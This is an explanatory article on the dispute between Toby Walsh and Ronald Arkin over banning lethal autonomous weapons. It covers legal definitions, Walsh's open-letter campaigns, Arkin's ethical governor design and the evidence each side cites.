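# Toby Walsh, Ronald Arkin and the dispute over autonomous weapons

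## The dispute and the people in it

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. United Nations documents use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS; campaigners against them say "killer robots". Two academics have come to represent opposing views on whether states should ban these weapons even if they might one day kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Toby Walsh, an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher at UNSW Sydney, has campaigned for an international ban since the mid-2010s. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks a ban is premature because it could rule out a way to protect people whom soldiers now kill in anger, in haste or by mistake.

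Arkin and Walsh disagree less than talk of killer robots suggests. Arkin wants the weapons regulated and would accept a ban if research showed that they could not spare civilians. Walsh grants that some autonomy can make weapons more accurate, and he does not object to robots that clear minefields. They disagree about whether the possibility of saving civilian lives is a reason not to rule out fully autonomous weapons.

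### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In a 2017 paper for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Arkin borrowed Foss's definition of lethal autonomy as the ability to attack a selected target "without human initiation nor confirmation", both in choosing the target and in giving the command to attack. A commander still gives the machine a mission, as he would a soldier, and the machine may use force only in support of that mission. Arkin also set aside the philosophical sense of "autonomy", which involves free will and moral agency. Roboticists use the word to mean only that people have delegated a decision to a machine they programmed beforehand.

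By this test, autonomous weapons are old. Arkin's examples include cruise missiles, fire-and-forget missiles, mines and the close-in guns that defend ships, and he cites a count of at least 30 countries that have such systems or are developing them. In a 2018 talk in Sydney, transcribed in UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Lethal Autonomous Robots*, he added the CAPTOR sea mine, which launches a torpedo when it detects a particular signature. Nobody confirms the shot, because underwater communication is too poor.

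In *Written Evidence (AIW0026)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in April 2023, Walsh described autonomous weapons as those that "identify, track and target without human oversight". He gave this definition because the inquiry asked for one, but he thought the search for precise wording distracts from regulation, and he pointed out that treaties on nuclear weapons never define a nuclear weapon. He expected diplomats to settle on an informal line that would permit the Royal Air Force's Brimstone, a fire-and-forget missile, and exclude more sophisticated weapons, especially those that operate on their own for minutes, hours or days.

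Under Arkin's definition, a weapon is autonomous if it acts without human approval, even if an operator watches it throughout and is ready to override it. Walsh's definition requires the absence of human oversight, so on a natural reading it excludes such a weapon. The line Walsh draws informally also depends on how long the machine acts alone, which is not a factor in Arkin's definition.

When Arkin calls lethal autonomy inevitable, he partly means that it already exists, and he asks what a treaty would do about weapons now in service. Walsh's pre-emptive ban, which states would adopt before a weapon is in wide use, is aimed at more capable machines. Brimstone is therefore evidence for Arkin's claim but not against Walsh's. Walsh's line is hard to apply to some weapons, though. Arkin mentions Israel's Harpy, which can pick its own target once released and was on the market long before anyone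 had agreed where "minutes" should begin. Arkin prefers to argue about named systems, and he told the Sydney audience that he would sign up to a ban on the Terminator if someone proposed one.

### The rules an attacker must follow

Both men judge autonomous weapons by international humanitarian law (IHL), the laws of war, whose main texts are the Geneva Conventions and their protocols. Two IHL rules come up repeatedly in the dispute.

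Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. A related rule protects fighters who are too badly wounded to fight. Arkin's favourite case is a video from an Apache attack helicopter. The crew saw three men planting bombs beside a road, which made them lawful targets, and killed two of them with the helicopter's cannon. The third crawled under a truck, came out staggering and collapsed. One voice on the recording said he was wounded. Another ordered the gunner to hit him anyway, and the gunner did. Arkin says he has shown the case to large numbers of American military lawyers and asked whether his robot should take that last shot; all but one said no. An informal poll proves little about the law, but the case shows people failing where the legal answer was plain. A machine in the same position would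 have to recognise that the man was out of the fight. Arkin himself listed this kind of recognition among the "profound technological challenges" still to solve in *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, a guest article for IEEE Spectrum in August 2015.

Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Arkin describes a building held by enemy fighters, where a commander can call in an F-16 to bomb it and kill everybody inside, or send in a force to take it. He uses the example to ask how much a commander may delegate to a robot, but it also illustrates proportionality. Whether the bombing is lawful depends on how many civilians are in the building and how much its capture matters to the battle, and the answer may change if a family comes home. Stephen Goose, who directed the arms division of Human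 Rights Watch, said in *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that a slight change in the facts can change the judgment considerably. He added that the US Air Force calls proportionality "an inherently subjective determination".

Meaningful human control, a demand that emerged in the UN talks, is that a person keep real control over decisions to use force, but states have never agreed on what it means. The Phalanx, a gun that defends warships, illustrates the difficulty. A supersonic missile flying just above the waves would destroy the ship before anyone could reach the commander, so the commander sets the gun to automatic beforehand, without making a decision about any particular missile. Arkin asks whether control means approving every pull of the trigger or authorising the system from higher up, and he doubts that anyone has a good answer.

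The question is harder when the target is a person. South Korea tested a Samsung Techwin sentry gun in the demilitarised zone on its northern border and later withdrew it. The gun could track people from kilometres away and fire without a further command if its operators allowed it. Arkin thinks such a place is suitable for a robot because fences and warnings keep civilians out. But whoever switches on a sentry gun cannot know who will walk into view, whereas a ship's commander can be fairly sure what a supersonic object is.

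IHL also has the Martens clause, which covers weapons that no specific rule addresses by appealing to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Walsh told the British inquiry that autonomous weapons clearly violate the clause, and cited opinion surveys as evidence. Arkin treats it as the legal argument available to people who simply dislike the thought of robots killing, and notes that nobody has settled how to measure the public conscience.

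### Walsh's campaign

Walsh dates his activism to around 2013. In a 2019 New York Times interview, which the NZ Herald republished, he recalled reading about robotic weapons and realising how few of his colleagues had thought about them. Those who had thought about them believed they were far in the future. The drones flying over Afghanistan had pilots on the ground, and Walsh judged that making them autonomous was a small technical step.

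He began by organising debates at scientific conferences, but his accounts of their dates differ. In 2023 he placed them in 2013 and 2014, at the two leading AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI; in the 2019 interview he spoke of a single debate in 2015. The later date has better support, at least for AAAI. *A Summary of the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Morris, Koenig and colleagues, 2015) records a debate on autonomous weapons at the January 2015 meeting in Austin, Texas, with Goose and Arkin as the speakers.

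Walsh said that not long after his debate, the physicist Max Tegmark asked him to help circulate a letter. Tegmark had helped found the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Walsh and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, presented the letter at IJCAI in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. The letter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". These included armed quadcopters that hunt for people who fit preset criteria, but not cruise missiles, which Arkin counts as autonomous weapons.

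The signatories mainly argued that autonomous weapons would lead to an arms race. If one major power pressed ahead, others would follow, and because the weapons need no rare materials, they would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories did not claim that robots could never obey the laws of war. They addressed Arkin's concern in one sentence, saying that AI could make battlefields safer for civilians in many ways without new tools for killing. A reader could therefore agree that a well-built robot might do everything Arkin hopes and still sign.

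Very many people signed the letter, though the totals are hard to interpret without dates. Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 others had signed by 29 July 2015. An update to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) put the totals at 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others by 15 January 2016. The letter's own page has since shown 34,378 signatures, without a date for the count.

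A second letter followed in August 2017, again at IJCAI, this time in Melbourne. Scimex (2017), a science news service, named Walsh as a key organiser and counted 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries among the signatories. They included Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. In the closing lines, which the Future of Life Institute (2017) reprinted, the founders implored governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". This wording is softer than a call for a ban, though people often describe the letter as one. The World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017) drew attention to the difference, noting that the demand for a ban was in the press release.

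In 2018 Walsh turned his attention from governments to KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university that had opened an AI weapons laboratory with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Korean media had reported projects that included armed quadcopters. More than 50 researchers from 30 countries joined a boycott, according to *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018). The boycott became public on 4 April and was over by 9 April. KAIST told Times Higher Education that it had no intention of working on autonomous weapons, and Walsh announced that the signatories accepted its guarantees. The boycott got a public commitment from KAIST, but it is hard to say how much it changed, since the university denied ever having planned to work on such weapons.

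Walsh does not oppose military AI in general. He says he has spoken about half a dozen times at UN meetings and was an expert adviser on the British defence ministry's 2022 AI strategy. In May 2022 Russia banned him indefinitely for criticising its army's use of AI.

### Arkin's research

Arkin, by contrast, came to the subject as a scientist whose work the military was funding. He has taken research money from the US Navy, the US Army and DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), as well as from Sony and Samsung. He says he does no classified work and keeps no lethal robots in his laboratory.

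Arkin told the Sydney audience that he became uneasy when robotics started to succeed. Machines were moving out of the laboratory, and the armed forces were among the main funders in the United States. At a 2004 meeting on robot ethics in San Remo, Italy, he heard people from Geneva explain which bullets are acceptable for killing people. They favored slow, fat bullets because a person has a better chance of recovering from the wound. He had not known that such rules existed. Later he saw the Apache video at a navy workshop.

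From 2006 to 2009 Arkin ran an unclassified project, funded by the US Army, to test whether robots might in some circumstances behave better than soldiers. He wanted a machine that could refuse to engage a target and could report soldiers who broke the rules. The military was "not necessarily happy" about that, he recalled, but paid him to study it. The project led to a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, and to the ethical governor, a software component that blocks a robot's unlawful attacks.

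The book's argument brought Arkin to the UN in May 2014, when states met in Geneva for their first talks on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular arms. The meeting opened with a debate between Arkin and another roboticist, Noel Sharkey (Siegel, 2014, *Ron Arkin and Noel Sharkey debate lethal autonomous weapons at UN*). Going into the meeting, Arkin opposed both an outright ban and the fielding of any system that could not comply with IHL, according to Georgia Tech's *It’s Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations* (2014).

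People often call Arkin a proponent of autonomous weapons, but he rejects the label. "I am not Pro Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems", he wrote in 2015 in his half of *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, a pair of opposing essays in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. He opened his Sydney talk with the same correction. He says he is against killing but expects wars to continue, and he finds what happens to civilians in them unacceptable. Consistent with this, he asks for a moratorium, a temporary halt, while researchers find out whether the machines can do better.

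### Where the two have met

Walsh and Arkin have left few direct exchanges in print, though they are often set against each other. Arkin's best-known opponents in public debate were Sharkey in Geneva and Goose in Austin. Walsh recalls organising a debate that was probably the one in Austin. If so, he gave Arkin a hearing before the field's leading researchers about six months before asking them to sign an open letter opposing Arkin's position.

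After the 2015 letter, Walsh and Arkin each published a defence of his position, but neither addressed the other. Arkin's article in IEEE Spectrum called a ban premature and did not name Walsh. He was clearly answering that summer's campaign, because the version in Georgia Tech's *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature* (2015) links its mention of an outright ban to a Spectrum piece on why "we really should" have one. Walsh's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, in The Conversation, replied point by point to the philosopher Jai Galliott, who had called the letter "misguided" and "reckless".

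The best-documented event linking Walsh and Arkin is Arkin's talk at UNSW on 30 May 2018. The person who introduced him said of the case for autonomous weapons, "There is one argument that I respect", and told the audience that it was Arkin's. The transcript from the UNSW Centre for Ideas credits the introduction to Rob Brooks, but the speaker may well have been Walsh, for whom the remark would be a striking concession. The speaker said that many in the room had heard him on the subject and knew how he felt about it. The university's advance notice, *Lethal Autonomous Robots and the plight of the non-combatant* (2018), carried biographies of Arkin and Walsh and did not mention Brooks, and the page with the transcript lists Walsh as a speaker. The remark is not safe to quote as Walsh's until someone checks the voice on the recording. Arkin looked forward to a discussion afterwards, but the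 transcript ends with his talk.

Walsh has engaged with the argument, usually without attributing it to Arkin. In the 2019 interview he described the view that machines might be more ethical because frightened people do terrible things in war, credited it to "some", and answered that nobody knows how to program anything as subtle as IHL. In his 2023 evidence to the British inquiry, he addressed the claim that autonomous systems could reduce civilian harm by aiming better than people do, and replied that a weapon under human control could do the same. He did not name Arkin on either occasion, although both men had put their names to a joint roadmap in 2019 on how states might regulate the weapons.

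## Arkin's case that robots could protect civilians better than soldiers

Arkin assumes that people will go on fighting wars. In the talk that the UNSW Centre for Ideas transcribed, he encouraged any pacifists in the audience to find a way to stop wars, but he saw little in history to suggest they would succeed. He also holds that soldiers under the stress of combat break the laws of war, even after training. A machine would therefore be worth using if it followed those laws better than soldiers in the same position, even if it sometimes broke them. Arkin believes that engineers can eventually build such a machine, at least for a few narrow tasks. He expects it would save civilian lives, so he concludes that states should not cut off the research that might produce it.

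Much of Arkin's case depends on the standard that robots are held to. In his Communications of the ACM essay, Arkin (2015) called the soldiers' record an "unfortunate low bar". In Sydney he compared the robots to self-driving cars, saying that people tolerate enormous numbers of deaths caused by human drivers but treat one death in a Tesla as the end of the world.

Arkin's own project found that many people hold robots to a higher standard than soldiers. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), his final report to the US Army Research Office, summarised an online survey of roboticists, policymakers, military personnel and the public. Of the respondents, 66% wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier, and 56% thought it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life in open warfare or covert operations. The typical respondent was a well-educated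 American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties, so these percentages do not represent the general public. Arkin accepts a lower standard because he judges by outcomes. He counts fewer civilian deaths as an improvement, whether a person or a machine did the killing.

He has used two different standards, though. In 2015 he asked whether robots could obey IHL better than soldiers. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, an opinion piece for the Boston Globe, Arkin (2020) asked whether they could outperform soldiers "with respect to noncombatant casualties". IHL permits some attacks that kill civilians, so a robot that never broke the law could still kill many of them. How many lives it saved would depend on what share of civilian deaths comes from crimes and mistakes, which Arkin does not estimate in either piece.

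### What the 2006 survey found

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from the US Army. Its fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV) studied American forces in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006 and collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that it was the first of these teams to include marines and the first to examine ethical behaviour. Commanders in Iraq had asked for the ethics research to help them improve training in ethics.

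Arkin reproduced the survey results in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17% across both services agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. The researchers also asked whether troops would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, and 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would. The transcript of Arkin's Sydney talk gives 70% instead of 17%, but someone almost certainly misheard him, because he immediately added that the audience might think the number small.

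Most of these answers concern attitudes. A marine who would not report a friend has not necessarily harmed anyone, and "did not agree" may include people who were unsure. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that the troops with such thoughts had not acted on them, which she credited to good leadership and training. That assurance is hard to accept, because if about half the force would not report a crime, a lack of reports is weak evidence that none took place.

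In the same survey, about 10% of the troops admitted to unnecessarily hitting or kicking a noncombatant or damaging Iraqi property. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that misconduct became more frequent as stress rose. Angry soldiers were about twice as likely as calm ones to mistreat civilians, and violations were also more common among soldiers who had lost a team member. These results support Arkin's claim that combat makes people behave worse. They do not show how often soldiers kill unlawfully, because the troops admitted to hitting, kicking and damaging property, not to killing.

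Arkin also cites a sociological study of the Vietnam War, which found that all the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. These figures count witnesses together with those who took part, so they cannot be used to calculate a crime rate. Arkin has good evidence that soldiers sometimes break the law, but no figure that engineers could use as a target for a robot's conduct.

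### Why machines might do better

Arkin has given much the same six reasons since at least 2010. He usually starts with the point that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier who is unsure whether a figure in a doorway is armed may shoot to stay alive, whereas a robot could wait, move closer or let itself be destroyed. Robots would also feel no anger or fear, and they could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that works through walls, and combine information from many sources faster than a person can.

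His fourth reason concerns "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe and neglect whatever contradicts it. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He says investigators believe scenario fulfillment was partly to blame, and he argues that a robot need not be built to think this way. The last reason is that a robot working among soldiers could record and report their crimes, and its presence alone might deter some of them. This might do a lot of good, given how many of the troops in Iraq would not report a comrade, but an unarmed robot could do the same.

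These are reasons to expect that a machine could do better if its makers and owners wanted it to. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) conceded that nobody can guarantee that an army would build a robot to value civilian lives above its own survival. Arkin's 2010 paper lists reasons people kill civilians in war, including genocide, collective punishment and profit as well as revenge, recklessness and error. A machine without anger might help with the last three, but a government that kills civilians as a matter of policy would have no reason to install such restraints.

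Arkin wants robots only for the moments when bullets are flying and people have no time to think. In Sydney he said that the crew of a Predator or Reaper drone, gathered around a screen and perhaps with a lawyer beside them, could make far better decisions than any robot of the time.

### How the ethical governor works

Arkin designed the ethical governor to show that software could enforce the laws of war. The name comes from the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe speeds. The governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and it can stop a lethal action before the weapon fires.

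It depends on a second component, the responsibility advisor, which a human operator must go through before the mission. Arkin and his colleagues built the advisor partly in reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because nobody could justly be held responsible for their war crimes. The advisor confirms that the operator has authority for the mission and checks the date of the operator's last training. The operator picks a mission that a commander has approved and reads its obligations to use force one at a time, along with relevant past cases. The operator then reviews any prohibitions that have changed since that training and types his or her name to accept responsibility. Arkin and his colleagues thought it naive to expect this process to settle every question of blame, but it does record who sent the robot and on what terms.

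Once the mission is under way, the governor works through a series of checks, set out as an algorithm in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012). Suppose the robot's controller proposes to fire at a group of people. The governor first turns data from sensors and other sources into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". If the robot has not identified the target with enough certainty, it may not fire, but it can move to get a better view.

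The governor next checks the prohibitions, which programmers derive from IHL and from the rules of engagement, a commander's orders about when troops may use force. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the shot. If none applies, it checks for an obligation, an instruction in the rules of engagement that requires an attack on this kind of target. Without one, the robot holds its fire, even if an attack would be lawful. Arkin's design therefore requires a human order for every shot, but the order covers a class of targets, and nobody approves each individual target.

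The governor checks for collateral damage last. It searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. It then compares the expected harm with the target's military importance. If no option is acceptable, the robot does not fire.

Put together, the checks amount to this rule:

Fire only if A ∧ D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ C

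Here A means a human has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, and military necessity exists. D means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Each F is a prohibition and each O an obligation, so every F must be false and at least one O must be true. C means the expected collateral damage is acceptable. In the more general notation of Arkin and colleagues, no response ρ may belong to the set of unethical lethal responses. If a proposed ρ does, the governor substitutes an acceptable alternative or the null response ø, doing nothing.

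The governor uses simple logic to apply hard judgments about proportionality that people have already made. In one of the group's simulated missions, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected bomb releases that would have damaged either building and chose one that spared both but could have killed the people in the taxi. It allowed that risk because the designers had rated the convoy important enough to justify some civilian harm. On their scale of one to five, the lowest-rated targets justified no collateral damage and the highest-rated justified even a high level of it. The numbers were hypothetical, but in any real version someone would have to choose them before the mission.

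Arkin and his colleagues also considered letting people overrule the governor. A single operator who thinks the robot is about to make a mistake can immediately stop it from firing. To make it fire against the governor's decision, two people must each send a separate authorisation, and the operator must read and tick off every prohibition the shot would violate. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and his colleagues suggested that designers might be wise to leave out this second override, so that the system could err only by not firing. A governor could also restrain a weapon that a person aims and fires, which is similar to Walsh's proposal for a weapon that can only call off an attack.

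A further component, the ethical adaptor, deals with attacks that go wrong. It keeps a running score that the group called guilt, though they did not suppose that the robot feels any. The score rises when an attack does more damage than the robot had predicted, and as it rises the robot loses its weapons, the most destructive first. In one simulation a bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building, neither of which the robot had expected. The score was

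0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

out of a maximum of 100, at which the robot would lose every weapon until humans had reviewed the mission. The factor of 0.75 reflects the importance of the mission. The two deaths themselves contributed only 2 points inside the brackets, while 50 came from exceeding the permitted number of civilian casualties and 25 from excess damage to buildings. Deaths that the commander had allowed for would have added very little. The group chose these weights arbitrarily for the demonstration, but they show how easily a designer can build a moral position into a constant.

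### The wounded man

The Apache video is a good test of the rule. At first all three men were lawful targets. If the rules of engagement required an attack on anyone planting bombs and no civilians were nearby, every condition was met and the governor would have let a robot fire.

Once the third man has collapsed, IHL protects him. If the governor has received the information that he is wounded, one of the prohibitions applies and the robot may not fire, even though he was planting a bomb a minute earlier and someone has ordered the shot. The algorithm reclassifies him as a noncombatant and signals friendly forces to take him prisoner. The truck may still be a lawful target, but the robot would have to destroy it without unacceptable risk to the man lying nearby.

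All of this depends on the robot noticing that he is wounded. In the video, a crew member said so. A robot would have to work it out from images of a man who stumbles a few metres and falls, and tell him apart from someone diving for cover. If it failed, no prohibition would apply, and the rule as the group wrote it would permit the shot. Designers could instead require positive evidence that a target can still fight, but the robot would then fire less often.

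Arkin and colleagues assumed that a robot could identify its targets accurately, but acknowledged that this was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". Arkin told the Sydney audience in 2018 that deep learning was producing significant advances, mostly on narrow problems, but he still listed distinguishing fighters from civilians among the hard problems.

The group tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for planning robot missions, pairing it with a controller that tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, a drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery was protected cultural property. The scenario was based on a real event in 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a Taliban gathering at a funeral. It shows that software can reproduce a decision that people got right if it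 has the correct facts about the target and its surroundings, but the tests did not address whether a robot could perceive those facts.

The Apache case would have been a better test of whether a machine can prevent a human crime than the responsibility advisor's trial was. In the trial, an experimenter played an inexperienced operator, and the advisor displayed the relevant rules about prisoners before the mission began. This showed that the right text appeared on the screen. The group left it to later experiments to test whether reading the text makes operators obey the law more often.

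Arkin has never claimed to have a finished system. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he described the work as "baby-steps" and said that other researchers might find far better approaches. In his 2017 paper for UNODA, he wrote that ethical autonomy was still in the early stages of basic research and that its use on the battlefield was "likely a decade or two away".

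### Arkin's conditions

Arkin proposes using robots for narrow missions, not to replace armies. He thinks a robot can operate with what he calls bounded morality, without a person's full moral understanding. Designers encode only the standards that matter for one mission, and the robot does not fire outside those bounds. His examples are clearing buildings, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter such as the Korean demilitarised zone, where South Korea tested its sentry gun.

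Arkin would use the robots in high-intensity wars between states and keep them out of counterinsurgencies, where fighters live among civilians. This restriction makes the task easier, but it also makes his evidence less relevant, because the American troops whose failings appear in the 2006 survey were fighting a counterinsurgency. Clearing buildings is also an odd choice for someone who wants few civilians nearby, since people live in them.

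He also wants robots to fight alongside soldiers, partly because he thinks people must stay on the battlefield to understand how horrible war is. One of the objections to his proposal that worries him most is mission creep. Soldiers are good at finding new uses for equipment, so a robot designed to guard an empty border might end up guarding a street.

Arkin often compares autonomous weapons with precision-guided munitions. Human Rights Watch has argued that armies that own such munitions have a moral duty to use them in cities, because they kill fewer civilians than unguided bombs. Arkin thinks the same duty could apply to autonomous weapons if they too saved lives, and he finds it contradictory for the organisation to demand a ban before anyone has done the research. But a guided bomb only has to hit a target that a person has chosen, whereas an autonomous weapon also has to choose the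 right target. Human Rights Watch can consistently welcome more accurate bombs while doubting that a weapon can choose targets well. The comparison does support the narrower point that if autonomous weapons were shown to spare civilians, anyone who refused to use them would have to justify the extra deaths.

Arkin directs his boldest argument at fellow researchers. He wrote that if they all declared that machines could never outperform soldiers, even in narrow situations where people are at their worst, he would take them to be saying that AI in general is unattainable. This argument works against someone who says "never" but also expects machines to match human intelligence, because a machine that could do everything a person can do could also recognise a wounded man. AI's progress since 2015 has also made "never" harder to defend.

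Few of Arkin's opponents, however, need to claim that AI is unattainable. They can argue that the machines will not be reliable soon, that nobody could verify them well enough to trust them, or that armies would buy cheaper weapons without the safeguards. They can also argue that a person should make the decision to kill, however clever the machine is.

Arkin asks for a moratorium because he does not know whether the robots will work. He thinks it premature to ban weapons that states have not yet defined, and he has cited legal scholars who believe that existing IHL may protect civilians adequately. In 2015 he supported a halt to both "development and deployment" and urged vigorous research, but did not say where research ends and development begins. The 2020 article is clearer, proposing that research continue but that no system be used in war until it has demonstrated a benefit to civilians.

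That article, from October 2020, is Arkin's last known statement of the position, and he appears to have said nothing publicly on the subject in 2025 or 2026. He wrote in it that if the technology cannot reduce collateral damage, "then indeed it should be banned". He did not say how long researchers should be given to find out whether it can, or who would decide that they had failed.

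## Walsh's reply to the ethical case

In *Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*, an extract from his 2018 book *2062* published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Walsh called Arkin's claim that robots could be more ethical than soldiers "the most interesting and challenging argument for autonomous weapons". Most of his replies concern consequences. He thinks the robots will fail, or that the wrong people will get them. He also thinks it is wrong for a machine to decide who dies, an objection that would apply even if every robot worked perfectly.

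### Whether anyone can build an ethical robot

Walsh (2015), in *Why we should ban killer robots*, called it "fanciful" to imagine that anyone knows how to build an ethical robot, and expected the work to take many decades. By 2018 he thought researchers would eventually succeed. Arkin agrees that the task is hard. In his 2017 paper for UNODA he explained that ethical codes are abstract, their terms change meaning with context, and their rules often conflict in particular cases. But he thinks a battlefield robot can avoid much of this, because states have already agreed on the laws of war and the robot has to apply them in only one kind of mission. He cited several prototypes, including an underwater vehicle from the US Naval Postgraduate School that carries out a search while staying out of forbidden areas.

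Staying out of a marked area is much easier than judging whether a man is surrendering. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) argued that Arkin's ethical governor rests on an impoverished view of ethics. Whether a killing is murder depends on intention, rights and legitimacy, and Sparrow doubted that a computer could keep track of such concepts. This is a good reason not to call the robot ethical. It is a weaker objection to Arkin's project, which needs only lawful behaviour, because a robot can hold its fire without understanding why murder is wrong.

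Walsh's more practical objection in 2015 was that machines could not yet apply distinction or proportionality. Sparrow wrote that a robot hunting armed men must tell a rifle from a folded umbrella and allow for places where men carry rifles as a matter of honour. He added that judging proportionality requires knowing what the attack is meant to achieve, whether the chance will come again and what other means are available. Sparrow found it hard to imagine a computer doing this without human-level general intelligence.

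He thought the problem was easier with some targets, though. Submarines, aircraft and tanks look different from civilian objects to a sensor, and against such targets he thought robots might even be more reliable than people. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, made a similar point in the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018), saying that a weapon can recognise a radar more accurately than it can recognise a fighter who wears no uniform.

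This concession helps Arkin less than it seems to. Robots are most reliable in places such as under the sea, where there are few civilian lives to save. Two of the missions Arkin proposes, clearing rooms and countering snipers, require a robot to tell people apart, often in cities, and Sparrow expected robots to fail at this for the foreseeable future.

AI has come much closer to human-level intelligence since Sparrow wrote. But Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2026 that the most advanced systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, according to an AFP report in Gulf News, *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026). These systems also generally run in data centres, so a drone needs a radio link to use them.

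### Hackers, terrorists and rogue states

Walsh argues that even if someone built an ethical robot, an enemy could make it behave unethically, because nobody knows how to build a computer that cannot be hacked. Arkin has acknowledged this objection and says that he answers it in his other writings. Walsh's own work also suggests a reply. He calls the radio link to base the weakest link in a Predator drone and notes that people have sabotaged drones by jamming it. A robot that needs no such link gives an attacker one fewer way to interfere. Hackers also threaten weapons under human control, because they can feed the operator false information. The remaining objection is one of scale, since a flaw in shared software could affect every robot that runs it, whereas corrupting one soldier does not corrupt the others.

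Walsh also argues that terrorists and rogue states will not install ethical software. He told the British inquiry in 2023 that he trusted Britain's armed forces to use AI responsibly but worried about everyone else. He thought others would use autonomous weapons before they were accurate enough for a responsible army, because a weapon that kills the wrong people half the time is arguably more terrifying than a precise one.

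Even a perfect governor would not answer this objection. Arkin's best reply is that careful people cannot keep the technology from careless ones by refusing to work on it. In *Counterpoint*, Arkin (2015) warned fellow researchers that if their work had any value, "someone somewhere someday will put it to work in a military system". If he is right, a ban might stop only the armies that would have installed a governor. Walsh's argument therefore depends on whether a treaty could slow the spread of the weapons.

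### Who answers for a robot's mistakes

In his 2023 evidence, Walsh called accountability the fundamental legal and technical challenge of autonomy. He argued that people must keep meaningful control because only people can be held accountable for a killing. Arkin agrees that a human must always bear responsibility, and he would extend that responsibility to scientists, industrialists and policymakers as well as commanders and soldiers.

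Responsibility is hard to assign when a commander took every reasonable care and could not have predicted what the robot did. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, the political scientist Horowitz (2016) considered holding the commander accountable anyway, as armies generally do when a unit commits war crimes. He thought this arguably unfair if the machine had malfunctioned, but it would give commanders a strong reason to use only robots they trusted. He also pointed out that existing weapons raise the same problem. When an American Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003, nobody was held personally accountable for the malfunction.

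Walsh has a stronger argument about modern AI. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Walsh says people have little idea how such systems work or where they will fail. If a weapon that used one made a mistake, a commander could truthfully say that nobody saw it coming. Arkin's governor is easier to inspect, because programmers write out its prohibitions. But it relies on the robot's sensor data, and if a trained model interprets that data, people will again have little idea how the model works or where it will fail.

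### From doubting the robots' accuracy to fearing it

In 2015 Walsh also denied that robots would be more effective than people. His evidence was the Drone Papers, leaked American military documents that The Intercept had published a few days earlier. He wrote that nearly nine in ten people killed by drone strikes were not the intended target, even though a human had made the final decision. He predicted that the figures would be "much worse" with a computer in charge.

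The figure comes from one five-month period of Operation Haymaker, an American special operations campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan, and does not cover drone strikes in general. Between January 2012 and February 2013, the campaign's air strikes killed more than 200 people, of whom 35 were intended targets. The rest were not necessarily civilians. Some may have been fighters travelling with the target, and some may have been relatives or passers-by. The military labelled them enemies killed in action unless evidence emerged to the contrary, so the label does not establish who they were either.

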